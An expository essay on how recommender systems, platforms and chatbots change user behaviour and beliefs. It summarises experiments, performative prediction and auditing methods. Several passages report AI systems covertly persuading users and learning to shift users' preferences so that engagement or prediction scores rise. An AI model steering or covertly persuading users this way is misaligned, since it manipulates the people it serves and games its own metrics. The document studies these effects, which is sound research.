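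Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on some questions, such as whether the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were acceptable. People who moved the other way didn't become less conservative. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after they switched to the chronological feed.

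If that is right, switching off an algorithm may not reveal the effects it has already had. Most participants in the 2020 experiments had used algorithmic feeds for years, which may partly explain why three months without one changed so little.

### A reminder to go to sleep

In spring 2022 a large Chinese video app recruited 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For a week, the app slightly boosted these videos in its recommendations between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others.

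The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Average night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher, even though fewer than a fifth of that group received a reminder. Each person got at most one boosted video, in an app that serves about 400 videos a day. Eight weeks later, night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

The researchers think the recommender system learned from the campaign. Suppose the system wrongly predicts that a user dislikes celebrity videos. It rarely shows her any, so it collects little data that could correct the prediction. Then the boost puts a singer's sleep reminder in her feed, and she watches it to the end. The system becomes more likely to show her similar videos, and she finds it harder to leave the feed.

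Luo and colleagues couldn't observe the system's learning directly, but its later recommendations showed signs of it. Users in the boosted group got more of the kinds of video that celebrity fans also tend to watch, such as gaming and anime. Their use of live streams, which the campaign didn't affect, stayed the same. The results for the following eight weeks fit this explanation less well, because the share of gaming videos in their recommendations rose by about 3.9 per cent while the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6 per cent. Perhaps some users got used to staying up late, and gaming videos are popular with people who are awake at that hour.

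Whatever its cause, this result matters for rules on safeguards, such as the effective breaks at night that the European Commission wants TikTok to introduce. A regulator who only checked that reminders appeared on the screen would have approved this campaign, even though measuring night use for two months would have led to its rejection.

### Habit and self-control

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to estimate how much people use social media against their own wishes. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), they recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for twelve weeks in 2020.

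In one experiment, researchers offered some participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of certain apps over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes less a day during that time, and 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, since using them less for a while made people want them less later. Other participants got a tool for setting their own daily limits, which reduced their use by about 22 minutes a day. They weren't paid to set limits, which suggests that some of them wanted to use their phones less.

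The economists used these results in a model of how people choose between present and future pleasures, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That would be about 46 minutes a day for someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps.

Such a figure compares what people do with what they would do if they had perfect self-control. It doesn't isolate the effect of design features such as autoplay, though supporters of design rules often treat it as a measure of what platforms do to people. Self-control can fail without such features, as when someone eats too many plain biscuits that nobody designed to be irresistible. The figure also leaves out other kinds of influence, such as a ranking that leads people to buy one drill instead of another. It does show that a platform's viewing figures are poor evidence of what its users want.

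### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, tested how persuasive this makes chatbots. They paid people in Britain to discuss policy questions by text with an AI or a human, both of which tried to change their minds. The human persuaders included four world champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

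The AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their advantage seems to come mostly from how much information they provide. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. In another experiment, an AI asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

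In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. The distinction is sensible, but people in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied were bad at inspecting the reasons. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

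The participants in these studies had agreed to sit through a political discussion, which most people using a chatbot never do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only when the subject came up naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or saving money.

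Eight weeks of this covert campaign moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds. Their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the question had been on a ballot, the covert campaign would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The estimate for the covert campaign is uncertain enough that it may have had no effect.

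The covert campaign was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The mentions were also brief, and people who saw more of them didn't change their minds more. Even so, the covert group as a whole rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the unmodified version did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it.

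The comparison with the open conversation is somewhat unfair, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after it ended, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Large effects on attitudes also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A 21-point shift in May would probably be much smaller by a November election.

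*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. That may be true of elections so far, but it is too early to conclude the same about commerce. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, whereas someone who asks which cordless drill to buy has raised the subject herself and wants a recommendation. If she then clicks on an ad and talks to a seller's sponsored agent, her situation is much closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign. Velez and colleagues also gave their model a cautious instruction and didn't train it to persuade, though a company with money at stake might.

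### Why clicks move more easily than beliefs

These experiments use different measures, so nobody can rank their effects exactly. Still, changing a button or a feed often substantially changes what people accept or how long they stay, while showing people different political content for weeks usually changes their opinions little.

Platforms can change clicks more easily than beliefs, partly because a click takes a second and needs no conviction. The people who accepted the identity theft plan through a trick question didn't come to believe in identity theft protection, and half of them didn't know they had accepted it. The platform also controls almost everything that affects a click, including the options, their order and their timing. A person's beliefs about taxes have many other influences, such as her family, her job and what she already thinks, which continue to affect her after she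 closes the app.

Platforms also get much better feedback on clicks than on opinions. A recommender system learns within seconds whether someone watched a video, and it can test other choices millions of times a day. It rarely gets data on whether the video changed the viewer's opinion of immigration, so it can't easily learn which videos do. A chatbot has less of this problem, because people often tell it what they think.

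The experiment on hostile posts is an exception to this pattern. People's feelings about the other party changed, but there was no significant difference in how long they spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. A platform that monitored only engagement would have concluded that the intervention had no effect. It might have been able to make its users less hostile to each other without losing much engagement.

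### What an average can hide

Suppose a feed makes one user in a hundred sleep two hours less a night and doesn't affect anyone else. On a platform with 100 million users, that would be a million people, but the average loss across all users would be only 1.2 minutes. In an experiment with 1,000 people in each group, ordinary differences in how long people sleep could easily separate the averages by two or three minutes, so the researchers would probably report no effect.

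The dieting woman whose feed fills with meal diaries could be in a minority like this. To detect such a minority, researchers have to decide in advance who might be especially vulnerable and recruit enough of them, or look at extreme outcomes as well as averages. Piccardi and colleagues checked whether hostile posts affected some groups more than others and found no significant differences, but their sample of 1,256 people was too small to reveal a small group with an unusual reaction. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average, for instance if videos about sadness comfort some viewers and make others feel worse.

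An effect that is small for each person can matter if enough people experience it. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Bond and colleagues (2012) found that these users were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw no reminder. They estimated that the reminder produced 340,000 extra votes, including votes by those users' friends. Zittrain's worry about a platform that reminds only one side's supporters therefore doesn't depend on anyone being easy to persuade.

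A weak average effect therefore doesn't show whether a platform is harmless or harms a group of people whom the average hides. Supporters of limits sometimes argue as though it showed that such a group exists, but researchers have to look for the group to find out.

### What short experiments miss

Most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and three months, while many people have used the same platforms for more than ten years. A habit or a change in taste could build up too slowly for a short experiment to detect. If a feed made someone 0.01 standard deviations more hostile every month, the change would be too small for an ordinary study to detect after one month, but it would reach 1.2 standard deviations after ten years. Effects can also fade or level off, as they did after the conversations about policy, so it would be a mistake to estimate a year's effect by multiplying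 a one-week result by 52. Velez and colleagues surveyed people every week and found no clear sign that the covert campaign's effect was growing.

Short experiments also usually change one person's app but not her friends'. A teenager who stops using Instagram for a month may feel left out because everyone else is still there. If her whole class stopped, they might find other ways to meet, and stopping could have the opposite effect on her. Another problem occurs when people in different groups share a recommender system. Data from users of the Chinese app who saw the sleep reminders may have slightly changed the feeds of those who didn't, which would make the measured effect too small.

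### An experiment that would settle the question

To measure how much a platform changes what people do, independent researchers would need to run an experiment inside it for at least two years. One group would keep the current service, a second would get a feed that ranks posts without using their behavioural data, and a third would keep the personalised feed but lose autoplay, endless scrolling and most notifications. Comparing the second and third groups with the first would show how much of the platform's influence comes from personalisation and how much from those design features. The results would help to decide between data rights and design rules.

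The researchers would assign whole towns or schools to each version, so that friends got the same one, and train a separate recommender system for each group, so that one group's data didn't affect another's recommendations. They would include people who had just joined, because the old algorithm helped to form long-standing users' habits and the lists of accounts they follow. They would keep tracking everyone for some months after the experiment ended.

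The researchers would measure time, spending, sleep, mood, political attitudes and whether people had stayed on the app longer than they meant to. They would also need to examine the worst outcomes as well as the averages. If 5 per cent of users normally sleep less than five hours a night and the personalised feed raises this to 6 per cent, the researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Assigning whole towns rather than individuals to each group would require many more. A large platform has enough users for this, and the results would also give a minimum estimate of its *performative power*, meaning the largest average change in behaviour it could cause by changing its algorithm.

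Getting consent would be the hardest part. If researchers ask permission, they can study only volunteers, who may differ from other users. Not asking would repeat what angered people about Facebook's 2012 experiment. Researchers would also need to agree on when to stop if one version was clearly hurting people. The 2020 election studies came closest to this design, but every participant had volunteered, nearly all had used the algorithmic feed for years, and the feed changes lasted only three months.

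## Why an accurate prediction does not show whether the user was changed

Without an experiment like that, people have to judge from a platform's records whether it changed its users, and the records are often not enough. Suppose the video app that sends notifications half an hour after people's bedtimes predicts that two users with an 11 p.m. bedtime, Anna and Ruth, will return before midnight. It notifies both at 11.30, and both open the app two minutes later. Anna was awake and would have opened it anyway, but Ruth was nearly asleep and opened it only because of the notification. The app's log has the same three entries for each woman: a prediction, a notification and a visit.

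The app's log doesn't record whether each user would have returned without the notification. A larger log doesn't help if the app notified everyone. If the app forecasts that 80 of 100 notified users will return and 80 do, the forecast is correct, even if only 50 would have returned anyway and the notifications brought back the other 30.

### The driver-risk example

Shmueli and Tafti describe how a platform could exploit this to sell predictions, a strategy they call predict-then-modify. In their example, a ride-sharing or social media platform wants to sell drivers' risk scores to an insurance company. The two firms agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the platform's app while driving, and to test predictions made seven days ahead. The platform picks a sample of drivers and uses a model it has already trained to give the insurer a prediction for each.

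For the next seven days, the platform nudges each driver towards his predicted figure. It can send more notifications to drivers it predicted would be heavy users and fewer to those it predicted would be light users. At the end of the week, the insurer compares the predictions with what the drivers did, finds a close match and buys the scores.

For a week, the platform's nudges made some drivers with high scores look at their phones more than they otherwise would have. This made them riskier drivers, although the insurer wanted the scores so that it could avoid such drivers. The scores will also be less accurate than they were in the insurer's test, because the platform nudged only the drivers in the sample. If the platform nudged all drivers after the sale, the scores would stay accurate, but more drivers would be in danger.

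The example is fictitious. Shmueli and Tafti write that they don't aim to offer new evidence, and they report no platform that has done this. But they argue that the strategy is likely, because platforms increasingly automate their personalisation and profit from accurate predictions. A platform might still decide that causing crashes to sell risk scores is bad business.

### How a push lowers the measured error

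Statisticians usually divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts. *Noise* is the variation in behaviour that remains among people who look the same in the data. *Bias* is the gap between these people's true average behaviour and the model's average prediction. *Model variance* is how much the prediction would change if engineers trained the model on a different sample. With σ² for the variance of the noise,

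$$\text{expected error} = \sigma^2 + \text{bias}^2 + \text{model variance}$$

Now suppose the platform pushes people's behaviour. A driver's behaviour can still differ from his prediction for three reasons. He varies around the new average, the new average differs from the model's average prediction, and this particular trained model differs from the average one. Shmueli and Tafti square the total gap and average it, which leaves one squared term for each reason. The new average is the old one plus the average effect of the push, so the middle term becomes the square of effect plus bias:

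$$\text{expected error after the push} = \tilde{\sigma}^2 + (\text{effect} + \text{bias})^2 + \text{model variance}$$

The mark over σ means this is the noise under the intervention. The platform can therefore reduce its error by cancelling the model's bias or by making people behave more alike.

Suppose drivers with a certain profile would use the app at the wheel for an average of 50 minutes a week, and the model predicts 60. The bias is the true average minus the prediction, or −10. The noise variance is 100, and the model learned from so much data that its variance is 0. If the platform does not influence the drivers, the expected squared error is 100 + (−10)² + 0 = 200. Now suppose the platform sends notifications that add 10 minutes on average and reduce the differences between drivers, which cuts the noise variance to 64. The error falls by about two-thirds, to 64 + (10 − 10)² + 0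 = 64, although the model is no better.

A push can also overshoot. If the noise stayed at 100, adding 20 minutes would bring the error back to 200, and adding 25 would raise it to 325. When the model underestimates driving risk, pushing drivers to be safer reduces the error. Shmueli and Tafti imagine a model that fits a straight line to a curved relationship between distance and risk, and so overestimates some drivers' risk and underestimates others'. To reduce its error, the platform would make the overestimated drivers more dangerous and the underestimated ones safer. If a model has no bias, the platform can reduce its error only by making drivers more uniform.

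For simplicity, the formula treats the push as fixed while the trained model varies from sample to sample. If a platform aimed each push at its model's prediction, the push would follow the model's random errors and could cancel some of the model variance too.

### What the insurer can't find out

The insurer could not detect the platform's push by running an *A/B test*, the business term for a randomised experiment, on a discount. Suppose it offers half the drivers, chosen at random, a discount for leaving their phones alone. Without the push, drivers offered the discount average 45 minutes on their phones and the others 50. With a push that adds 10 minutes, the averages are 55 and 60. The test measures only the effect of the discount, which is 5 minutes either way because the random division puts pushed drivers in both groups.

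If the platform tried to bring every driver to 60 minutes, it would push the drivers with the discount harder, and the insurer might wrongly conclude from the result that discounts don't work. To detect the push, someone has to randomise which drivers are pushed and leave the rest alone as a *holdout group*. Only the platform can do that, unless a contract or a law gives someone else the power.

The insurer can't work backwards from the error it sees either. In Shmueli and Tafti's notation, the push changes the expected error by

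$$\tilde{\sigma}^2 - \sigma^2 + \text{effect}^2 + 2 \times \text{effect} \times \text{bias}$$

In the example this is 64 − 100 + 100 − 200 = −136, but the insurer knows only that the final error is 64. An unbiased model with a noise variance of 64 would have the same error without any push. So would a model that predicts 60 minutes for drivers who average 30, if the platform could raise that average to 60 and cut the noise variance to 64. Without the push, the noise variance would be 100 and that model's error would be 1,000.

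The platform could estimate the effect of its push, but Shmueli and Tafti think some of the other quantities would be difficult or impossible to estimate. A holdout group avoids this problem because the platform can measure the prediction error directly among the drivers it did not push. An insurer could demand those figures before buying the scores and check the scores again on new drivers afterwards.

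### Predictions that confirm themselves

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. Such a prediction can come true because of its own effects, even if nobody is trying to make it look accurate. This happens when a recommender system predicts that people will watch a video and displays it prominently, and people watch it because it is prominent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that predictions can also defeat themselves, as when a traffic app reports a quiet road and drivers fill it.

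The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's effect. If the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will be right even after everyone has heard it.

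A feed can arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction without anyone intending it. Suppose an app shows a cook's videos more prominently the longer it predicts a user will watch them, and one user watches for 20 minutes a week plus 0.6 minutes for every minute predicted. The app predicts 30 minutes and she watches 38. Engineers retrain the model on the new data, so it predicts 38 and she watches almost 43. After more rounds, the prediction settles at 50, because 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50. From then on, the prediction matches her viewing at every check, but she would have watched for only 20 minutes if the app had predicted zero and given the videos no extra prominence.

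A model in this position is *performatively stable*, which means that its owner has no reason to change it based on data collected while it is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. They also describe a 2020 proof that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people react weakly enough to the model and some technical conditions hold. Platforms retrain their models constantly, so a close fit with fresh data is weak evidence that a model captured how people behaved before it was used.

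A self-confirming prediction can also do harm without looking wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines this in medicine. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, so their doctors spare them a tiring treatment that would have helped. The patients then do badly, and the model looks accurate. The paper also proves that if a model's stated probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model hasn't changed the outcomes and was useless for their decisions. A hospital that checks only whether a model stays accurate could therefore keep a harmful one, or reject one that helped patients avoid the outcome it predicted.

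### Learning, steering and performative power

A platform can therefore improve its predictions in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning* and *steering*. Learning means fitting the model to people as they are, while steering means changing people so that the model fits them better. A new model's error after release equals its error on today's users plus the change in error caused by users reacting to it. Learning reduces the error on today's users, while steering works through their reaction. In the driver example, steering produced the entire fall from 200 to 64.

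How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} E\left[\text{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

Here z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm switched to algorithm f. "Dist" measures the gap between the two, for instance in minutes of viewing, and E averages that gap over random variation. The rest of the formula averages the gap over all users U and takes the largest average that any algorithm available to the firm could produce.

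Because the formula measures each person's gap before averaging, opposite effects don't cancel out. If a new ranking makes one user watch 20 minutes more and another 20 minutes less, the ordinary average effect is zero, but the average gap is 20 minutes. This addresses the concern that averages can hide effects on individuals, but it makes the exact figure hard to measure, because nobody can observe one person under both algorithms at once. Researchers can more easily find a lower bound, because a firm that could produce an effect of a given size has at least that much power.

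Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can reduce a firm's prediction error by at most 4 × L × P, where L is how sharply the error changes when people's data change and P is the firm's power. A firm with little power therefore has to rely on learning. In their simplified model of a market, a firm has more power if it can personalise its decisions and less if users have alternatives. Two competing firms with interchangeable services can end up with no power. Social networks are far from interchangeable, because a user who leaves one can't take her friends with her.

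Hardt and colleagues stress that power is different from harm, and they suggest using the measure to find markets that deserve investigation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) similarly distinguishes how strongly a model changes the data it later learns from and how serious the consequences are. A phone alert about a parcel may bring almost everyone to the door without hurting anyone. A regulator who investigated only the most powerful systems could also miss one that badly hurts a few people.

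### The top slot on a search page

Hardt and colleagues show how to get a lower bound from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Narayanan and Kalyanam compared ads that narrowly won the top slot with ads that narrowly missed it, so that the ads in the two positions were otherwise similar. An ad in the first slot got 0.0048 more clicks per *impression* (each time someone saw it) than an ad in the second.

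The average ad in the second slot got about 233 clicks for every 10,000 impressions, and moving to the first slot added 48, an increase of 21 per cent. A search engine could swap two ads, so its performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048. It could be much greater, since the search engine can also do other things.

The effect is large for an advertiser, who gets a fifth more visitors, but small across all searches, because the swap adds a click in only about one in 200. The study measured clicks, not purchases. A man who needs a drill may click on whichever shop comes first, in which case the ranking has changed which shop he visits without making him want a drill.

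The bound assumes that the ads one person sees don't affect what anyone else clicks on. This is reasonable for search ads but often wrong for social networks. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that decides which users can observe each other, when people care partly about doing what others do. Suppose residents are deciding whether to join a protest. The platform can raise turnout by showing them more of the people keenest to join, or lower it by showing them more of the reluctant ones, without inventing or hiding any particular post. The paper calculates the limits on how far the platform can shift turnout this way.

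### Estimating steering from ordinary records

Researchers who can't run an experiment usually compare similar people whom a platform happened to treat differently. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains why this often fails for recommender systems. These systems base their recommendations on each person's history, so people with the same history tend to get the same recommendations. If an app recommends diet videos to everyone who watched five last week, a researcher can't find anyone who watched five and wasn't recommended more.

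Cheng and colleagues' solution relies on outside events. Suppose the price of Bitcoin jumps in week one, and some people watch more videos about cryptocurrency. The app's recommendations in week two still partly reflect what people watched in week one. In week two an unrelated event changes people's viewing again, so that some who watched different amounts in week one now watch the same amount but get different recommendations. The researcher can then compare what these people watch in week three. One such event isn't enough, but Cheng and colleagues prove that two in a row are enough in their general model if the app responds to changes in viewing.

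The method assumes that only the recent past matters, apart from long-term habits that the researcher can include in the description of a person's current state. Critics of platforms worry about slow changes that such a description might miss. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and American avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, not on a platform. They treated the price as the platform's action and purchases as the users' behaviour. They want to ignore the distant past because matching cases on a longer history makes comparisons harder to find. In the avocado data, they could always find a comparison when they matched on one earlier period, but when they matched on nine, they had none for about a quarter of the cases they needed to estimate the effect of high prices.

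### Pushes that nobody planned

A reinforcement learning system could learn to predict-then-modify without anyone at the company thinking of it. In the driver example, engineers could produce this just by rewarding the system for a small gap between last week's prediction and this week's behaviour. Because last week's prediction is already fixed, the system would learn to change the driver's behaviour to match it. Shmueli and Tafti point out that engineers could set such a goal by mistake or on purpose.

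Even an ordinary goal can create an incentive to change users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender system that its owner judges by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can score better by predicting better, by changing what its users like, or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. They call the incentive to change users *hidden* if the system learns as though the incentive weren't there. A change to the training method can reveal it.

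The researchers demonstrated this with a simple test. A program had to predict two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would vary less in the next round and be easier to predict. Under ordinary training, the program did not exploit this. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs several copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. The programs now often predicted more than 0.5, giving a wrong answer in one round that made the next round easier. Nobody had changed their goal, but the selection favoured copies that had made their own later predictions easier.

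In a simulated news feed, the same training method made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. The researchers tried moving the programs between separate environments, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated feed.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could change, and made users with certain tastes more predictable than others. They compared a reinforcement learning system that maximised long-term engagement with a short-sighted one that accounted only for the next choice. The long-term system moved users strongly towards a predictable set of tastes and got an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted system. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by the tastes users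 had started with, the long-term system got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99.

The short-sighted system also changed users' tastes, though less, so a rule against long-term optimisation wouldn't entirely solve the problem. When the researchers penalised the long-term system for unwanted changes, its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21. The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would raise engagement. The results are therefore good evidence that a system can change users when doing so raises engagement, but not that this is often the case in real feeds.

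*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) applies the same concern to AI systems in general. It presents a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change, partly because of what the system does, and finds that existing training methods may reward questionable influence. If an assistant talks a user into wanting an expensive drill and she then gives the conversation five stars, her rating comes from preferences the assistant helped to create.

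When a recommender system becomes more accurate, its engineers may not know why. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that the system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed on their own, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its goal.

### The choice of baseline

To measure how much a platform changed someone, a researcher has to compare what the platform did with a baseline, which is something else it could have done. Ruth's notification has an easy baseline, because the app could have sent nothing. But a feed has to show videos in some order, and any order makes some easier to find than others, so "no influence" has no definite meaning for a feed.

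The choice of baseline can change the direction of the result. Suppose a woman watches 60 minutes of diet videos a week on a personalised feed.

| Baseline | Diet videos per week under the baseline | Measured effect of the personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her viewing when she joined | 20 minutes | +40 minutes |
| Posts from accounts she follows, newest first | 70 minutes | −10 minutes |
| Videos chosen at random | 5 minutes | +55 minutes |
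| What she says she wants to watch | 0 minutes | +60 minutes |

A chronological feed is the most familiar baseline. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes requiring a platform's filtered feed to stay close to a baseline feed for the same user, such as recent posts from the accounts she follows. Two feeds are close if they would lead people to similar beliefs and decisions. An auditor could test this from the algorithm's output, without seeing its code or users' personal data. Nobody would have to decide which posts are acceptable, so the researchers hope the rule would be compatible with American free speech law.

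Cen and colleagues accept that a user who follows conspiracy theorists would go on seeing conspiracy theories. A more serious problem is that the platform may have helped choose the accounts she follows, as X's algorithm seems to have done in the 2023 experiment. A chronological baseline would count posts from those accounts as her own choice. It also favours accounts that post often and makes little sense for an app where people mostly watch strangers.

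Using the tastes a person had when she joined as the baseline avoids the problem of accounts that the algorithm recommended, but it makes every later change look suspicious. Someone who discovers woodworking through an app and is glad of it has still moved away from her baseline. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline a "very crude" proposal and also try a random feed, because people's tastes change even without a recommender system. But a random feed reflects whatever people have uploaded, so if a third of the videos on an app are about dieting, about a third of the feed will be too.

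Hardt and colleagues ask how far a platform could move people from where they are now, so it makes sense that they use its current algorithm as the reference point. That reference point can't show how far the platform has already moved them. The current algorithm may also change during a study, as Luo and colleagues think it did in the Chinese experiment with bedtime reminders. If so, a researcher who used the app's ordinary feed as a baseline before and after that campaign would have used two different baselines.

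The meta-preferences paper suggests a standard based on *meta-preferences*, which are people's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to care less about dieting. This standard allows for changes that people welcome, and it fits the case of Ruth, who set a bedtime because she wanted help stopping. But many people have no settled view about how their tastes should develop, and a platform that can change someone's taste in videos might also change her view of what her taste should be.

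### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to limit influence without banning it. They compare a person's expected preferences under the actual system with her expected preferences under a reference system, and write the gap at time t as Δ(t). The system has to satisfy two limits:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t$$

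B is the total influence budget, and δ_max is the most the system may use at any one time. A change counts against the budget for as long as it lasts, so a lasting change uses more of the budget than a brief one of the same size. Suppose a regulator measures the gap weekly, with a limit of 3 points a week and a budget of 20 points over ten weeks. A feed that shifts someone's preferences by 2 points in the first week and keeps them there uses 2 points every week and exhausts the budget in week ten. A feed that shifts them by 5 points for a single week uses a quarter of the budget but breaks the weekly limit.

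Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap, so in the example a feed could create a gap of 3 points overnight. They also average a person's preferences before measuring the gap, whereas performative power measures each gap before averaging. A regulator who applied their formula to the average of a whole population could miss a feed that pushed half its users one way and half the other.

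The proposal also leaves open the hardest choice, which is what to use as the reference. Kanwal and Tran suggest a system that intervenes as little as possible in some settings, and a human tutor in education. They recognise that non-intervention is a poor standard where someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. Measured against non-intervention, a feed that helped a gambler lose interest in betting could use up its budget faster than one that left him alone. They also discuss a cautious rule from the 2024 paper on changing preferences, which would accept only behaviour that is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always meets that standard, so a system that followed the rule might often do nothing.

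Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking narrower questions. The insurer wants to know how accurate the risk scores are when the platform isn't acting on them, so the right baseline is the notifications drivers would have received if the platform had made no predictions. To find out what autoplay does, researchers can compare the same feed with and without it. But the claim that a platform has changed what people want is too broad for such a comparison, and setting any baseline for it requires judging which influences are normal.

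Whoever makes that judgement should make it before seeing the results. If the company in the table could choose its baseline afterwards, it would choose the chronological feed and report that personalisation had cut the woman's viewing of diet videos by 10 minutes a week.

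## What auditors can establish in practice

An auditor who has chosen a baseline still has to collect evidence, often from a company that is reluctant to provide it. Suppose a regulator suspects that a video app uses late-night notifications to bring back people who have set a bedtime. The table compares five ways to investigate this.

| Method | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
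|---|---|---|
| Reading code and documents | Whether the software uses people's bedtimes, and what goal engineers gave it | How many people come back because of it |
| Automated test accounts | When the app notifies an account with a bedtime | How a person would respond |
| Data donated by users | When real people received notifications and opened the app | Whether they would have opened it anyway |
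| A browser extension that alters what volunteers see | How volunteers respond to changes on a web page | Effects inside phone apps |
| A randomised holdout group run by the platform | How many extra visits the notifications cause on average | Which of the visitors would have stayed away |

The last two methods can measure an effect because they change what a randomly chosen group of people sees. The other three can still produce evidence that a company has broken a rule about design or data.

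### Code, documents and test accounts

When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, outsiders learned that the system gave a predicted reply 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Such code shows what a company wants its software to achieve. If an auditor found that notification software used people's bedtimes and was rewarded for each visit, the company would struggle to argue that the timing was a coincidence. But the code wouldn't show her how many people the notifications kept awake. Internal documents are sometimes more useful, especially if employees have already run an experiment and recorded the results.

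Auditors can set up automated test accounts without the company's help. Researchers call these accounts "sock puppets" and use them to see how a system treats users with different characteristics (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021, *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*). Chen, Li and colleagues (2025, *Why am I seeing this*) used a language model to invent personas with weekly schedules and browsing histories. They then changed mainly one attribute, such as age, and compared the ads that websites showed to each version. Very different personas received clearly different ads, while similar ones received similar ads.

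This is good evidence of what websites show, but not of whether ads change behaviour, because the users are invented. Anna, who was awake at 11.30, and Ruth, who was nearly asleep, both opened the app's notification. A test account with the same bedtime would also receive the notification, but would open it only if programmed to. Likewise, an investigator who programs an account to watch every diet video can't learn whether the feed would lead a real person to watch them all.

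Social scientists have long used a similar method to study discrimination, by sending employers fictitious CVs that differ only in, say, the applicant's apparent race. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that such studies capture only a "thin slice" of the hiring process. They cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 looked at job offers. The others stopped at the invitation to an interview, which a fictitious applicant can't attend. An audit with test accounts similarly stops when the video reaches the screen.

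### Data donated by users

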